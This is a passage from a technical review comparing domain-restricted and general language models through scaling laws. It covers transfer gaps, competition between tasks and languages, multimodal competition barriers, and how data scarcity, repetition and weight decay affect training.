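Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the irreducible loss. As p grows, the term A × p^(−α) approaches zero and leaves G, the transfer gap, which is the loss that pretraining cannot remove and only fine-tuning data can reduce. When G is small, pretraining can achieve most of the possible reduction in loss.

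Barnett fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family. Pythia's developers released many saved versions from each training run, so Barnett could vary p without training anything from scratch. The 750 fine-tuning runs covered five datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | 95% interval for G | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 2.34–3.05 | 0.54 |
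| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.95–1.98 | 1.37 |
| Enron emails | 0.60 | 0.44–0.86 | 1.37 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.52–0.60 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.00–0.17 | 1.76 |

The cat genome has a much smaller gap than the encyclopedia of biographies from an invented world, even though DNA should be less familiar to a language model. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high irreducible loss, which leaves little for the model to learn. The sum G + E, the loss after unlimited pretraining and almost no field data, is about 3.1 for the encyclopedia and 3.2 for the genome. The formula treats most of the encyclopedia's loss as reducible with more entries, and most of the genome's as noise.

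That conclusion about the genome rests on very little data, since Barnett's fine-tuning sets contained only 10 to 1,100 tokens. A thousand tokens of DNA can't show what a model would learn from billions, and the estimate of E could be far too high for a model trained on whole genomes. A low G is therefore weak evidence that general pretraining covers a field, because the model may just have learned almost nothing from such a small sample. The Enron figure is weak for a different reason, since Pythia's pretraining data already included the emails.

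Barnett's formula and the 2021 law also give different predictions as field data grow. Suppose one model has had less pretraining than another and needs more field data to reach the same loss. Under Barnett's formula, it always needs the same multiple of the other model's field data, however much the other has. Under the 2021 law, that multiple falls steeply as field data increase. Liew and Kato compared Barnett's form with their own on much larger second-stage datasets. Their form, in which the advantage of pretraining fades as field data accumulate, cut the prediction error by about 30 percent on code and 48 percent on mathematics. On this point, the newer evidence supports Hernandez and colleagues.

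Barnett speculated that G shrinks as models grow. If so, general pretraining would cover more of every field at larger scales. Barnett could not test this because varying model size was too expensive, so the study used only one. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that Mikami and colleagues found larger models consistently reduced the gap when moving from synthetic to real images. This is encouraging for Barnett's idea, but it is far from a test on scientific data.

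### Does transfer still grow with model size?

Later evidence is mixed on the exponent β = 0.38, the part of the 2021 law that most directly supports a widening gap. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) isolates the change in loss caused by switching from general data to data from one field. The curves for different model sizes nearly coincided, which suggests that the switch affects small and large models equally. The paper notes that its models, which include sizes of 594 million and 1.7 billion parameters, are much smaller than mainstream ones.

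Liew and Kato's law leads to a similar conclusion. They extend it by adding a separate term for model size, B/N^β, and leave the terms for pretraining and field data unchanged. In that formula, at every model size, a given amount of extra pretraining lowers the final loss by the same amount and is worth the same quantity of field data. The formula fitted their results on code well for models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters.

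These findings don't refute the 2021 result. Hernandez and colleagues found that transfer grew with model size when a small Python dataset limited the models, whereas models in the newer experiments continue training on billions of tokens from the field. Larger models plausibly benefit more from pretraining mainly because they would otherwise run out of field data sooner. If so, transfer should grow less with model size in fields where data are abundant.

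*Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues, 2026) provides a small counterexample to that reading from particle physics. The researchers trained models to classify jets, the sprays of particles that follow high-energy collisions. Simulators can produce such data easily, so the researchers never had to repeat an example in the final stage of training. They compared training from scratch with pretraining on four mixtures of simulated jets, at 12 model sizes from about 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters.

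Pretraining on the broader mixtures lowered the loss at every size, and the benefit grew with model size. Broad pretraining also changed how best to use additional compute. For models trained from scratch, the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.52. After pretraining on the broadest mixture, the exponent was 0.22, so most additional compute should go to more data instead of a larger model. Pretraining only on the most common kind of jet lowered the loss but left the exponent almost unchanged, at 0.53.

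All four mixtures came from the same branch of physics, however. The broader ones contained jets more like those in the final test, so Uslu and colleagues could not separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of resemblance to the test. The pretrained models were also trained on a third more jets in total than the models trained from scratch. The experiment shows that the benefit of suitable pretraining can grow with model size even when field data are plentiful, but it doesn't show that text or other distant data would have the same effect.

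In vision, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that the amount of pretraining data affects results on the final task most, followed by model size and then by the amount of fine-tuning data. Model size also mattered more than fine-tuning data in the 2021 experiments, where ten times more parameters increased transfer about as much as 100 times more Python. Those experiments held the amount of pretraining data fixed, but general models have since grown in both size and pretraining data, so β alone probably understates how much their transfer has changed.

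### Which other fields help

Treating all pretraining data as one quantity hides the question of which parts of it help. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimated this from 52 open models of 70 million to 20 billion parameters whose developers had documented the training data. They sorted the data into eight fields and gave each field its own effect on how fast loss falls:

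L = E + A/N^α + (B/D^β) × ∏ₖ (uₖD)^(−γₖuₖ)

The formula is a domain-aware scaling law with a separate set of coefficients for each test. The share of training tokens from field k is uₖ. A positive γₖ means tokens from that field reduce loss on a given test faster than the baseline rate, and a negative γₖ means they reduce it more slowly.

On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the coefficients were +1.34 for mathematics, +0.47 for code, −0.45 for ordinary web pages, −0.69 for encyclopedias and −0.90 for books. A second coding test gave similar values for mathematics and code. Adding these coefficients raised the share of variation explained on HumanEval from 41 to 92 percent for models left out of the fit.

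The coefficient for mathematics is the most interesting of these for restricted models, because it suggests that a coding model would lose something by training on code alone. Its size is misleading because mathematics never made up more than a few percent of the training data in these models. At a share of 3 percent, it adds only about 0.04 to the data exponent. Because the total number of tokens is fixed, a negative coefficient, such as the one for books, may mean only that the material improves programming ability less than what it replaces.

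Hamidieh and colleagues also fitted separate curves to models trained on different versions of one dataset. Removing code from the full mixture lowered the data exponent on HumanEval from 0.45 to 0.18. This is a large drop in the rate of improvement, but, as with the filtering of medical text, it comes from removing the field being tested.

All of these estimates are observational, because developers chose the mixtures for their own reasons. The formula has eight fields, but two patterns account for 95 percent of the variation between mixtures, so the data contain much less information about each field than the list of coefficients suggests.

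To check the law, Hamidieh and colleagues trained new models on mixtures it predicted would be good or bad. For HumanEval, the good mixture was 50 percent mathematics and 40 percent code, and the bad one was 50 percent books and 40 percent encyclopedias. The good mixture's loss was 12 percent lower than an even mixture's at 30 million parameters, and 17 percent lower at 150 million. The law correctly ranked the good mixture above the bad one on all three tests. It was less reliable about the even mixture, which beat the good one on an instruction-following test at 30 million parameters.

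The successful coding mixture was much narrower than a typical general model's training data. The result supports adding a closely related field, mathematics, to code, but it does not support breadth for its own sake. Hamidieh and colleagues did not train a model on code alone, so the experiment does not show how much the mathematics contributed.

The law from Hamidieh and colleagues also uses the same coefficients for models of every size. When they refitted it to the 28 models with at least 1 billion parameters, the 13 largest reliable coefficients all kept their signs, though four were no longer clearly different from zero. The magnitudes also changed, but with so few models the researchers could not tell whether unrelated material such as books does less harm as models grow.

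## How competition between tasks shrinks in larger models

Fields in the training data compete for a network's capacity, and a larger network should have room for more of them. Huang and colleagues worked out how this competition unfolds in a network simple enough to analyse exactly, then looked for the same behaviour in language models.

### Which features a network keeps

The simple network learns several prediction tasks at once. A shared layer compresses each input into N numbers, where N is the layer's width, and a separate output layer for each task turns those numbers into a prediction. Each task depends on a set of features that no other task uses.

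A layer of width N can capture N features. Huang and colleagues prove that the total loss is lowest when these are the N features with the highest utility:

u = π × λ

Here π is the task's frequency in the training data and λ is the feature's strength, or how much the loss on that task falls when the network captures the feature. A small network therefore fails to learn rare tasks, and complex tasks that depend on many weak features, even if it could easily have learned them if trained on each one alone.

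For example, suppose a common task makes up 99 percent of the training data and its jth feature has a strength of 1/j² (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on). A rare task makes up the other 1 percent and has a single feature with a strength of 1. The table ranks some of the features by utility.

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, feature 1 | 0.9900 |
| 2 | Common task, feature 2 | 0.2475 |
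| 3 | Common task, feature 3 | 0.1100 |
| 9 | Common task, feature 9 | 0.0122 |
| 10 | Rare task, only feature | 0.0100 |
| 11 | Common task, feature 10 | 0.0099 |

A general network of width 9 captures nine features of the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. At width 10 it learns the rare task too. A network trained only on the rare task needs a width of 1. If the rare task were ten times rarer, the general network would need a width of 32, while the restricted one would still need only 1.

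This ranking describes the best possible network. It doesn't explain how training could produce that network when examples of the rare task hardly ever appear. During training, each batch of examples produces an update to the parameters, and Huang and colleagues show that the updates from common tasks have a maximum size:

‖G‖ ≤ 2 × √(μ × δ)

G is the combined update from the common tasks, μ is the highest utility among their features, and δ is the total utility of the common features that the network has not captured. As the network learns the common tasks, δ shrinks and those tasks no longer change the network much. In the example, the network leaves 39 percent of the common task's total utility uncaptured at width 1, but only 6 percent at width 9.

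Between rare examples, the common tasks keep producing strong updates, which in a narrow network erase the little it learned from the last rare example. A wide network retains that progress and builds on it. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for a set number of steps, such as 1,280, and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones far more. Extra training did not make up for a lack of width, since the loss stopped improving after 100,000 steps even in runs ten times as long.

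### The same pattern in language models

To test the idea on real text, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, and inserted examples of two artificial tasks. They picked 100 arbitrary tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In one task, the model saw two of these tokens and had to predict whether the first had the lower number. In the other, it had to predict the token whose number was the sum of the two, starting again from 0 after 99. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs appeared only in the test, so a model could not do well on those pairs by memorising answers.

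The frequency of these examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. On the addition task, only the larger models trained with frequent examples solved pairs that were not in their training data.

Huang and colleagues also measured how far the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that would improve performance on the comparison task. An overlap of zero means that learning from ordinary text does not affect performance on the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the overlap averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was almost exactly zero.

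Theory and experiment match convincingly for these two tasks, but both tasks are artificial and the largest model is small by current standards. Huang and colleagues also didn't test models trained on far more data than their size calls for, as many models now are. They note that making a task more frequent in the training data might be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. A domain-restricted model is the extreme case, because all of its training data comes from its field.

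### Catching up without overtaking

In the simple network, widening the layers reduces interference between tasks, which improves the general model's performance on the rare task only until it matches a network trained on that task alone. At width 10, both networks have learned the task's only feature, so widening the general one to 1,000 doesn't improve it further on that task.

Fading interference can raise the compute multiplier M towards 1 but not above it, which makes extrapolation risky. Suppose small experiments show a restricted model's lead shrinking as both models grow. Extending that trend may suggest that the general model will be well ahead at larger sizes, but if only interference is changing, the general model will catch up without taking the lead.

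The general model needs transfer to overtake the specialist, but the simple network has none because its tasks share no features. If the rare task's feature were the same as feature 5 of the common task, the two utilities would add up to 0.0496, and the network would learn the feature at width 5 instead of 10. More importantly, the network would also learn what it needs for the rare task from the common task's plentiful examples. The general model could then beat a restricted model that had too few examples to learn the feature well. Hernandez and colleagues measured this kind of benefit as effective data transferred.

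### The competition barrier

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, put competition and transfer into one formula. They did more than 250 training runs, with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters, on seven kinds of data: text, code, images, captioned images, speech, transcribed speech, and molecules written as strings of characters. They converted all the data into tokens so that the same architecture could learn it. They first fitted a scaling law to each kind of data alone. Then they trained models on seven pairs, such as speech with text, code with text, and molecules with code, taking half the tokens from each kind.

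For two kinds of data, i and j, the loss of the mixed model is

L(N, D_i, D_j) = [L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)] / 2 − C + A/N^α + B/(D_i + D_j)^β

The part in square brackets, divided by two, is the average loss of two separate models of the same size, each trained on one type of data. C is the most that transfer can reduce this loss. A/N^α is the loss added by competition for parameters, and B/(D_i + D_j)^β is the loss added by competition during training on a finite amount of data. The researchers fitted C, A, B, α and β separately for each pair of data types.

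Both costs shrink with scale while C stays fixed. The mixed model therefore beats the average of the separate ones once

C > A/N^α + B/(D_i + D_j)^β

The competition barrier is the set of model and data sizes at which the benefit of training on two modalities together equals the competition between them. For speech and text, the formula predicted that reaching the barrier with the least compute would take 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. The prediction is impressive because the largest model used to fit the formula had only 6.7 billion parameters.

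The predicted crossing point has only 1.6 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in Chinchilla. Reaching it with the least compute required a much larger model than the one that would minimize loss on the same compute budget, which is consistent with the two kinds of data competing for the network's capacity. The training curves also suggest competition. In one 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text, progress on speech stopped for about 15,000 steps while the overall loss kept falling. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that such stalls became less common as models grew.

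However, crossing the barrier is a lower standard than beating a specialist at equal compute. The mixed model gets as many tokens of each kind as the separate models had, so it trains for twice as long as either. A speech model given the mixed model's full training budget might still have done better on speech. The formula also averages the two losses, so a model could cross the barrier by improving a lot on one kind of data while getting slightly worse on the other.

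The constant C probably describes the benefit of mixing only over the range of data that Aghajanyan and colleagues tested. If the benefit never faded, the separate models would have a higher irreducible loss than the mixed one, which is implausible for a speech model with unlimited recordings. A law that covered much larger datasets might need to let C shrink.

### When the data must come in pairs

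The formula accounts for how much of each kind of data a model is trained on, but not for whether the two kinds appear together. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, kept the amount of each kind fixed and varied the share of examples that contained both.

In one experiment, a small network received images of four handwritten digits and recordings of four spoken digits, and had to give four answers. The images alone determined the first answer, and the recordings alone determined the second. Either was enough for the third. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of one handwritten and one spoken digit, so neither digit was any use without the other.

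Extra unpaired images and recordings improved the first three answers but never the fourth. On the fourth, the network did no better than guessing until it had about 2,900 different pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. Ma and Narayanan found a similar threshold, typically around 2,550 pairs, in a harder test where a model had to judge whether a sentence about two photographs was true.

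The order of the training data also mattered. When the pairs came first, the network learned the sum and then forgot it during later training on unpaired data, much as narrow networks forget rare tasks. The loss on the sum fell only a quarter as much when the pairs came last as when they were mixed in throughout.

Ma and Narayanan's law has a separate term for information that exists only in combination. When fitted to runs where fewer than half the examples were paired, the best version of the law predicted the results of fully paired training with an average error of 3.2 percent. The best law adapted from earlier work, which extended the formula from Aghajanyan and colleagues, had an error of 10.4 percent.

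If this carries over to large models, the breadth of a general model's data poorly predicts how much the model will gain. Papers that discuss molecules next to their structures could teach a model things it could not learn from the same amounts of prose and structures kept apart. But the experiments used small classification tasks and models of at most 210 million parameters, and Ma and Narayanan held model size fixed within each main experiment. Whether larger models need fewer pairs is unknown.

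### Translation between many languages

Translation allows a fairer comparison, because the specialist, trained on a single language pair, has the same size and maximum number of training steps as the general model. Shaham and colleagues trained models to translate from English into 15 languages, with data ranging from 156,000 sentence pairs for Gujarati to 52 million for Czech.

One set of runs varied the amount of data from other languages mixed with 15.2 million pairs of English and Spanish sentences. When Spanish made up a fifth of the total, interference was severe in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters. It was absent at 176 million, and at 704 million the other languages clearly helped. The ratio of parameters to Spanish data seemed to matter most. When the model and the Spanish data were both cut to a quarter of their size, the other languages switched from hurting to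 helping at the same proportion of Spanish.

The choice of added language mattered surprisingly little. With only 118,000 Spanish examples, French helped more than Chinese, but with the full Spanish dataset the difference almost disappeared. Spreading the same amount of non-Spanish data over 14 languages instead of one helped only slightly.

The table shows the change in BLEU for all 15 languages when a multilingual model replaces a specialist of the same size. BLEU scores how closely a translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100. A negative number means the specialist was better.

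| Language | Sentence pairs (millions) | 11M parameters | 44M | 176M | 704M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 51.8 | −2.9 | −1.8 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| French | 40.9 | −3.2 | −2.2 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Chinese | 26.0 | −6.5 | −3.5 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| German | 4.5 | −8.4 | −5.3 | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Latvian | 0.64 | −4.1 | +0.1 | +3.1 | +5.5 |
| Hindi | 0.31 | −1.7 | +3.1 | +8.4 | +10.6 |
| Gujarati | 0.16 | +0.9 | +3.1 | +7.2 | +9.0 |

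Sharing became more favourable to every language in the table as the models grew. But at the largest size, the five languages with the most data gained less than one point each, while the seven with under a million sentence pairs each gained between 4 and 11.

For the rich languages, most of the change came from the multilingual model losing its handicap, as Huang and colleagues' theory predicts. German had the largest handicap in the smallest model, probably because it had enough data for a good specialist but made up only about 2 percent of the multilingual mixture. The small lead that the multilingual model eventually took must come from something else, such as transfer. It is hard to tell whether this lead would keep growing, because the specialists for the five richest languages scored almost the same at 704 million parameters as at 176 million.

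For languages with little training data, the gap widened as the models grew because the specialist models got worse and the multilingual model got better. In Hindi, the specialist's score fell from 6.5 to 3.8, while the multilingual model's rose from 4.8 to 14.4.

Developers can also shift the balance between languages through sampling. The probability of choosing an example from a given language is

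P ∝ (share of the data)^(1/T)

T is called the temperature. At T = 1, the model trains on Czech 332 times as often as Gujarati, in proportion to the data. At T = 5, a common choice in earlier research, it trains on Czech only about three times as often. In the largest model, raising T from 1 to 5 improved Gujarati from 10.3 to 13.0 but left all five of the languages with the most data 0.3 to 1.1 points behind their specialists. At T = 2, Gujarati still reached 12.4 and none of the five fell behind. Shaham and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of severe interference came from badly chosen values of T. Even a general model large enough to avoid most interference can therefore lose to a specialist in a data-rich field because its developers gave extra weight to other fields.

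### The curse of multilinguality

Longpre and colleagues studied language models on a larger scale, with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They produced transfer scores for every combination of 38 languages. They measured fewer than 100 of these scores directly and estimated the rest from how a multilingual model's loss in one language changed when they trained it further on another. English was one of the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison. Help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, the benefit in one direction was almost unrelated to the benefit in the other.

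When two languages interfered with each other, their scores moved towards zero in larger models, as expected if competition fades with scale. When a language already helped another, the benefit grew modestly, by less than the interference shrank. This growth is some of the most direct evidence that transfer itself increases with scale.

Researchers use the phrase "curse of multilinguality" for the way each added language tends to make a model of fixed size worse at the others. Longpre and colleagues describe this with the formula

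L = E + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, which have equal shares of the training data, and D is the number of tokens in the language of interest. The fitted value of φ is 0.11, so more languages require more parameters. The fitted value of ψ is −0.04, so each language needs slightly less data of its own because training on the others helps. Adding languages raises the loss, but the increase gets smaller as the model grows. More training data also reduces this increase, though less effectively.

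To support four times as many languages without losing quality, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, which together require 3.8 times the compute. This is slightly less compute than training four separate groups of models, so it is a good option for a developer who wants all the languages.

A multilingual model is inefficient for someone who needs only one language. According to the formula, a model of four languages needs 3.8 times the compute of a single-language model to match it in that language, and a model of 50 languages needs about 44 times. The specialist's compute multiplier is therefore about 0.26 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The loss penalty shrinks with scale, but these multipliers stay the same because K, the number of languages, doesn't affect the irreducible loss, α or β.

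These multipliers assume equal shares for all languages and an unlimited supply of text. They also don't account for transfer growing with model size, which would raise the specialist's multiplier over time. For a language with plenty of text, though, they suggest that the specialist starts with a very large compute advantage.

Multilingual training is especially inefficient for English, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to English gaining less from other languages than they gain from it. Part of this inefficiency comes from the vocabulary rather than the training text, since a vocabulary designed for many languages made training less efficient even when the model was trained on only one language.

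The separate fits for English are not reliable for much larger models. The English-only model has a scaling exponent of 0.41 and an irreducible loss of 0.67, while the multilingual one has an exponent of 0.16 and an irreducible loss of zero. If both fits held at every scale, the English-only model would improve faster but eventually level off, and the multilingual one would slowly approach perfect prediction. Since no text is perfectly predictable, at least one of these curves must fail at some larger scale.

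### Starting from scratch or from a multilingual model

A developer who wants a model for one language can also adapt a multilingual one. Longpre and colleagues found that, for models with 2 billion parameters, training from scratch overtakes adaptation after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The multilingual model had trained on about 420 languages, with English making up 5 percent of its data and each of the other major languages about 1.4 percent.

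The comparison leaves out the compute that went into the multilingual model. If that counted, the model trained from scratch would pull ahead sooner.

Longpre and colleagues leave the cause of the crossover open. Other languages may still be taking up capacity in the adapted model. The cause may instead be an effect that Liew and Kato observed, in which heavily trained weights improve more slowly on new data, even data from the same field. Only the first explanation would count against training on many languages at once, so the crossover is weaker evidence for specialisation than it first appears.

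The compute needed to reach the crossover grew roughly as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the number of tokens grew roughly as N^0.65. A model ten times larger would need about 4.5 times as many tokens to reach the crossover, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would give it ten times as many. If the trend continues, training from scratch should be the better choice for larger models that follow this rule, as long as there is enough text.

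Few languages have that much text. The dataset in these experiments held 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 705 billion of Russian and 363 billion of French, each enough to pass the latest crossover without repetition. It held 125 billion tokens of Chinese, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. A Hindi model would have to train on all its text 18 times to reach even the earliest crossover, and the fitted trend doesn't account for how much less a model learns from repeated text.

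## What happens when a field runs out of data

Like Hindi, many scientific fields have limited data. Once a restricted model has trained on all the data in its field, the developer can only enlarge the model or repeat the data, and both help less and less. A general model can still train on new data from outside the field. If any of that data is useful in the field, the general model keeps improving there after the restricted one has stalled.

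Compute is growing much faster than data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that each year web text grows by 3 percent while pretraining compute quadruples. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medical data, mathematical text and high-quality code among the kinds of data in acutely short supply.

### A worked example

The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues can show how large this effect might be. With the constants given in *Agentic Large Language Models*, it is

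L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

If a field has 10^11 tokens and repeating them adds nothing, the last term can never fall below 410.7/(10^11)^0.28, or 0.34. The restricted model's loss therefore stays above 1.69 + 0.34 = 2.03, however large the model is.

Now suppose a general model has unlimited tokens, all as useful as the field's own. If its developer splits compute between size and data in the best way, the law reduces to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues give:

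C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

The general model reaches a loss of 2.03 at about 6 × 10^22 operations, with 11.5 billion parameters and 850 billion tokens. Beyond that budget the compute multiplier is infinite.

| General model's compute | Loss | Restricted model's compute for the same loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.31 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1 |
| 1 × 10^22 | 2.14 | 2.0 × 10^22 | 2 |
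| 3 × 10^22 | 2.07 | 4.5 × 10^23 | 15 |
| 5 × 10^22 | 2.04 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 630 |
| 5.9 × 10^22 | 2.03 | out of reach | infinite |

The two models are identical up to 1.2 × 10^21 operations, because neither has needed more than 10^11 tokens. After that, the multiplier rises abruptly. A measurement at 10^22 operations would give a factor of 2, with little sign that it would be infinite at six times the budget. Yet even at 5.9 × 10^22 operations, the restricted model reaches a loss of 2.11, only 0.07 higher than the general model's.

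Extra field data postpones the limit considerably. In this formula, the compute budget at which the general model pulls away from the restricted one grows as the field's data to the power 1.82, so ten times the data raises that budget 67-fold. If compute quadruples every year, the field's data must slightly more than double every year to keep up.

These constants describe general text, and a real field would have its own. They are uncertain even for text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, explains that this fitted formula was one of three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used to estimate the best split of compute. At the crossing point, the formula gives 74 tokens per parameter, far from the familiar rule of 20. The example is therefore more reliable for the shape of the effect than for its timing.

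### How useful the other data must be

Tokens from other fields are rarely as useful as the field's own, so we assume each counts as a fraction τ of a field token, as in the effective-data formula of Longpre and colleagues. The general model trains once on the field's 10^11 tokens and adds the amount of other data that minimizes its loss for its compute.

| τ | Compute at which adding other data starts to pay | Compute at which the general model passes 2.03 | Other tokens it needs by then |
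|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 5.9 × 10^22 | 0.75 trillion |
| 0.1 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 5.2 × 10^23 | 5.9 trillion |
| 0.01 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 57 trillion |
| 0.001 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 570 trillion |

The escape budget is roughly proportional to 1/τ. When τ is small, training on the field alone remains the better choice up to a large compute budget, but the advantage then reverses quickly. At τ = 0.01, the restricted model is ahead until 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Once the general model's training budget exceeds 5.1 × 10^24 operations, no amount of compute lets the restricted model match it.

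In the last row, the general model may run out of data too. If it had only 20 trillion other tokens at τ = 0.001, it would need about 7.5 trillion parameters and 9 × 10^26 operations to pass 2.03.

Measured values of τ vary widely. Hernandez and colleagues found that text was worth about 0.3 percent of its length in Python, which puts τ near 0.003. In the other direction, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that adding Python could double the effective data for natural-language tasks, which puts τ close to 1. The first figure comes from loss and the second from benchmark scores, so part of the difference may be due to the measure.

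The weakest assumption here is that τ stays constant. It implies that a model could eventually learn all of chemistry from enough cookery text. Text from other fields is probably of only limited use for learning chemistry, which is the idea behind Barnett's transfer gap. If it were never equivalent to more than an additional 10^11 chemistry tokens, the general model's loss would have its own floor of 1.97. The multiplier would still become infinite, but the general model's lead in loss would never exceed about 0.06.

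### Training on the same data again

The example is too pessimistic about repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, and their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, learned almost as much from four passes over 44 billion tokens as from one pass over 178 billion. Its final loss was only 0.5 percent higher. They replaced D in the scaling law with

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

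U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Early repeats count almost as much as fresh data, but D′ cannot exceed 16 times U. Using this limit in the worked example lowers the restricted model's floor from 2.03 to 1.85. The general model then needs about 9 × 10^24 operations to pass it, roughly 160 times as many as before.

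Repeating data can harm a model in practice, but this formula only allows repetition to stop helping. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and performs worse on new material. In its simplest version, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant. The penalty therefore grows with model size as well as repetition. The researchers tested the settings from each law for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. The 2023 law gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The new law's settings produced a clearly better model, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7 against 19.3.

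Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token on its second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as a fresh one. But they predict that with 500 million unique tokens, loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and that any compute beyond that point raises the loss. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that as models outgrow a fixed dataset from one field, the best number of passes approaches one.

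How soon more compute becomes harmful depends heavily on the training recipe, which Chai and Xiong kept fixed. Weight decay is an important setting because it pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorisation. Lovelace and colleagues reduced the harm from overfitting by about 70 percent by making weight decay ten times stronger.

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could be trained on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With standard weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, but loss fell steadily with model size when weight decay was much stronger, about 30 times the usual value for the largest models. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered loss further.

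| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Strong weight decay and averaging | 3.17 |

The full recipe was equivalent to having 5.17 times as much data. That is a big improvement, but the loss with unlimited data is about 1.9 in the same fits, so most of the extra loss caused by scarce data remained. In the worked example, a gain of this size would raise the general model's escape budget about 20-fold, which is a little over two years of growth if compute quadruples annually.

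The worked example may also understate how much scarce data hurts a larger model. In the law from Hoffmann and colleagues, a shortage of data adds the same amount to the loss at every model size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty grew with size in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, even with strong weight decay. The paper's remedy, which also trains the model on copies of the text with random words hidden, helped about as much as having 1.3 times the data.

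### General data makes repetition safer

A general model can also repeat the field's data, and may be able to repeat it more times than a restricted model can. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce dataset, such as German text or mathematical web pages, with unlimited general text. The best results came from repeating the scarce data up to 15 or 20 times, compared with the usual limit of about four when a model trains on one source. The fresh general text seems to keep the model from memorising the scarce data.

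*The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports a similar effect. When models trained only on field data during fine-tuning, their loss on unseen material started to rise after about five passes. But a model that had already trained on its music data 33 times, mixed into web text, overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model that had never trained on it. General data can therefore make field data more useful, even if the general data contains nothing about the field.

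Better training settings might give a restricted model some of the same protection. Sedova and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value. Xu and colleagues show that this setting can change how models compare when data is scarce. In their tests, diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, seemed to beat ordinary language models, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88. Strong weight decay removed that apparent advantage, lowering the loss to 3.48 for the diffusion models and 3.42 for the ordinary ones. However, Sedova and colleagues cite *Mix, Don't Tune*, a study of bilingual models in which mixing in another language worked better than tuning such settings.

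The most direct test of the data-budget account is a set of runs in which Sedova and colleagues supplied 60 billion tokens of German, enough that no model had to repeat any. In those runs, a higher share of German always gave a lower loss on German, and adding English did not help. When models had only a small German dataset, their loss levelled off while models with unlimited German kept improving, and the gap grew with the training budget. In these experiments, general data helped only as a substitute for missing field data. However, the German models had at most 539 million parameters, and Shaham and colleagues found that translation models of about that size were only just large enough to avoid interference.

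### Fields that make their own data

In some fields, compute can generate data. A program that learns Go by self-play plays both sides, and the rules determine who wins, so every game is a new training example. Hernandez and colleagues note that DeepMind's AlphaZero played 140 million games of Go and that OpenAI Five played more than 10,000 years' worth of the video game Dota. Both systems learned from scratch, so the supply of recorded human games didn't limit how long they could train.

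Generating data adds to the compute bill, but it need not produce a growing penalty. Suppose generating a token costs k times as much compute as training on it. The total compute is then

C = 6 × N × D × (1 + k)

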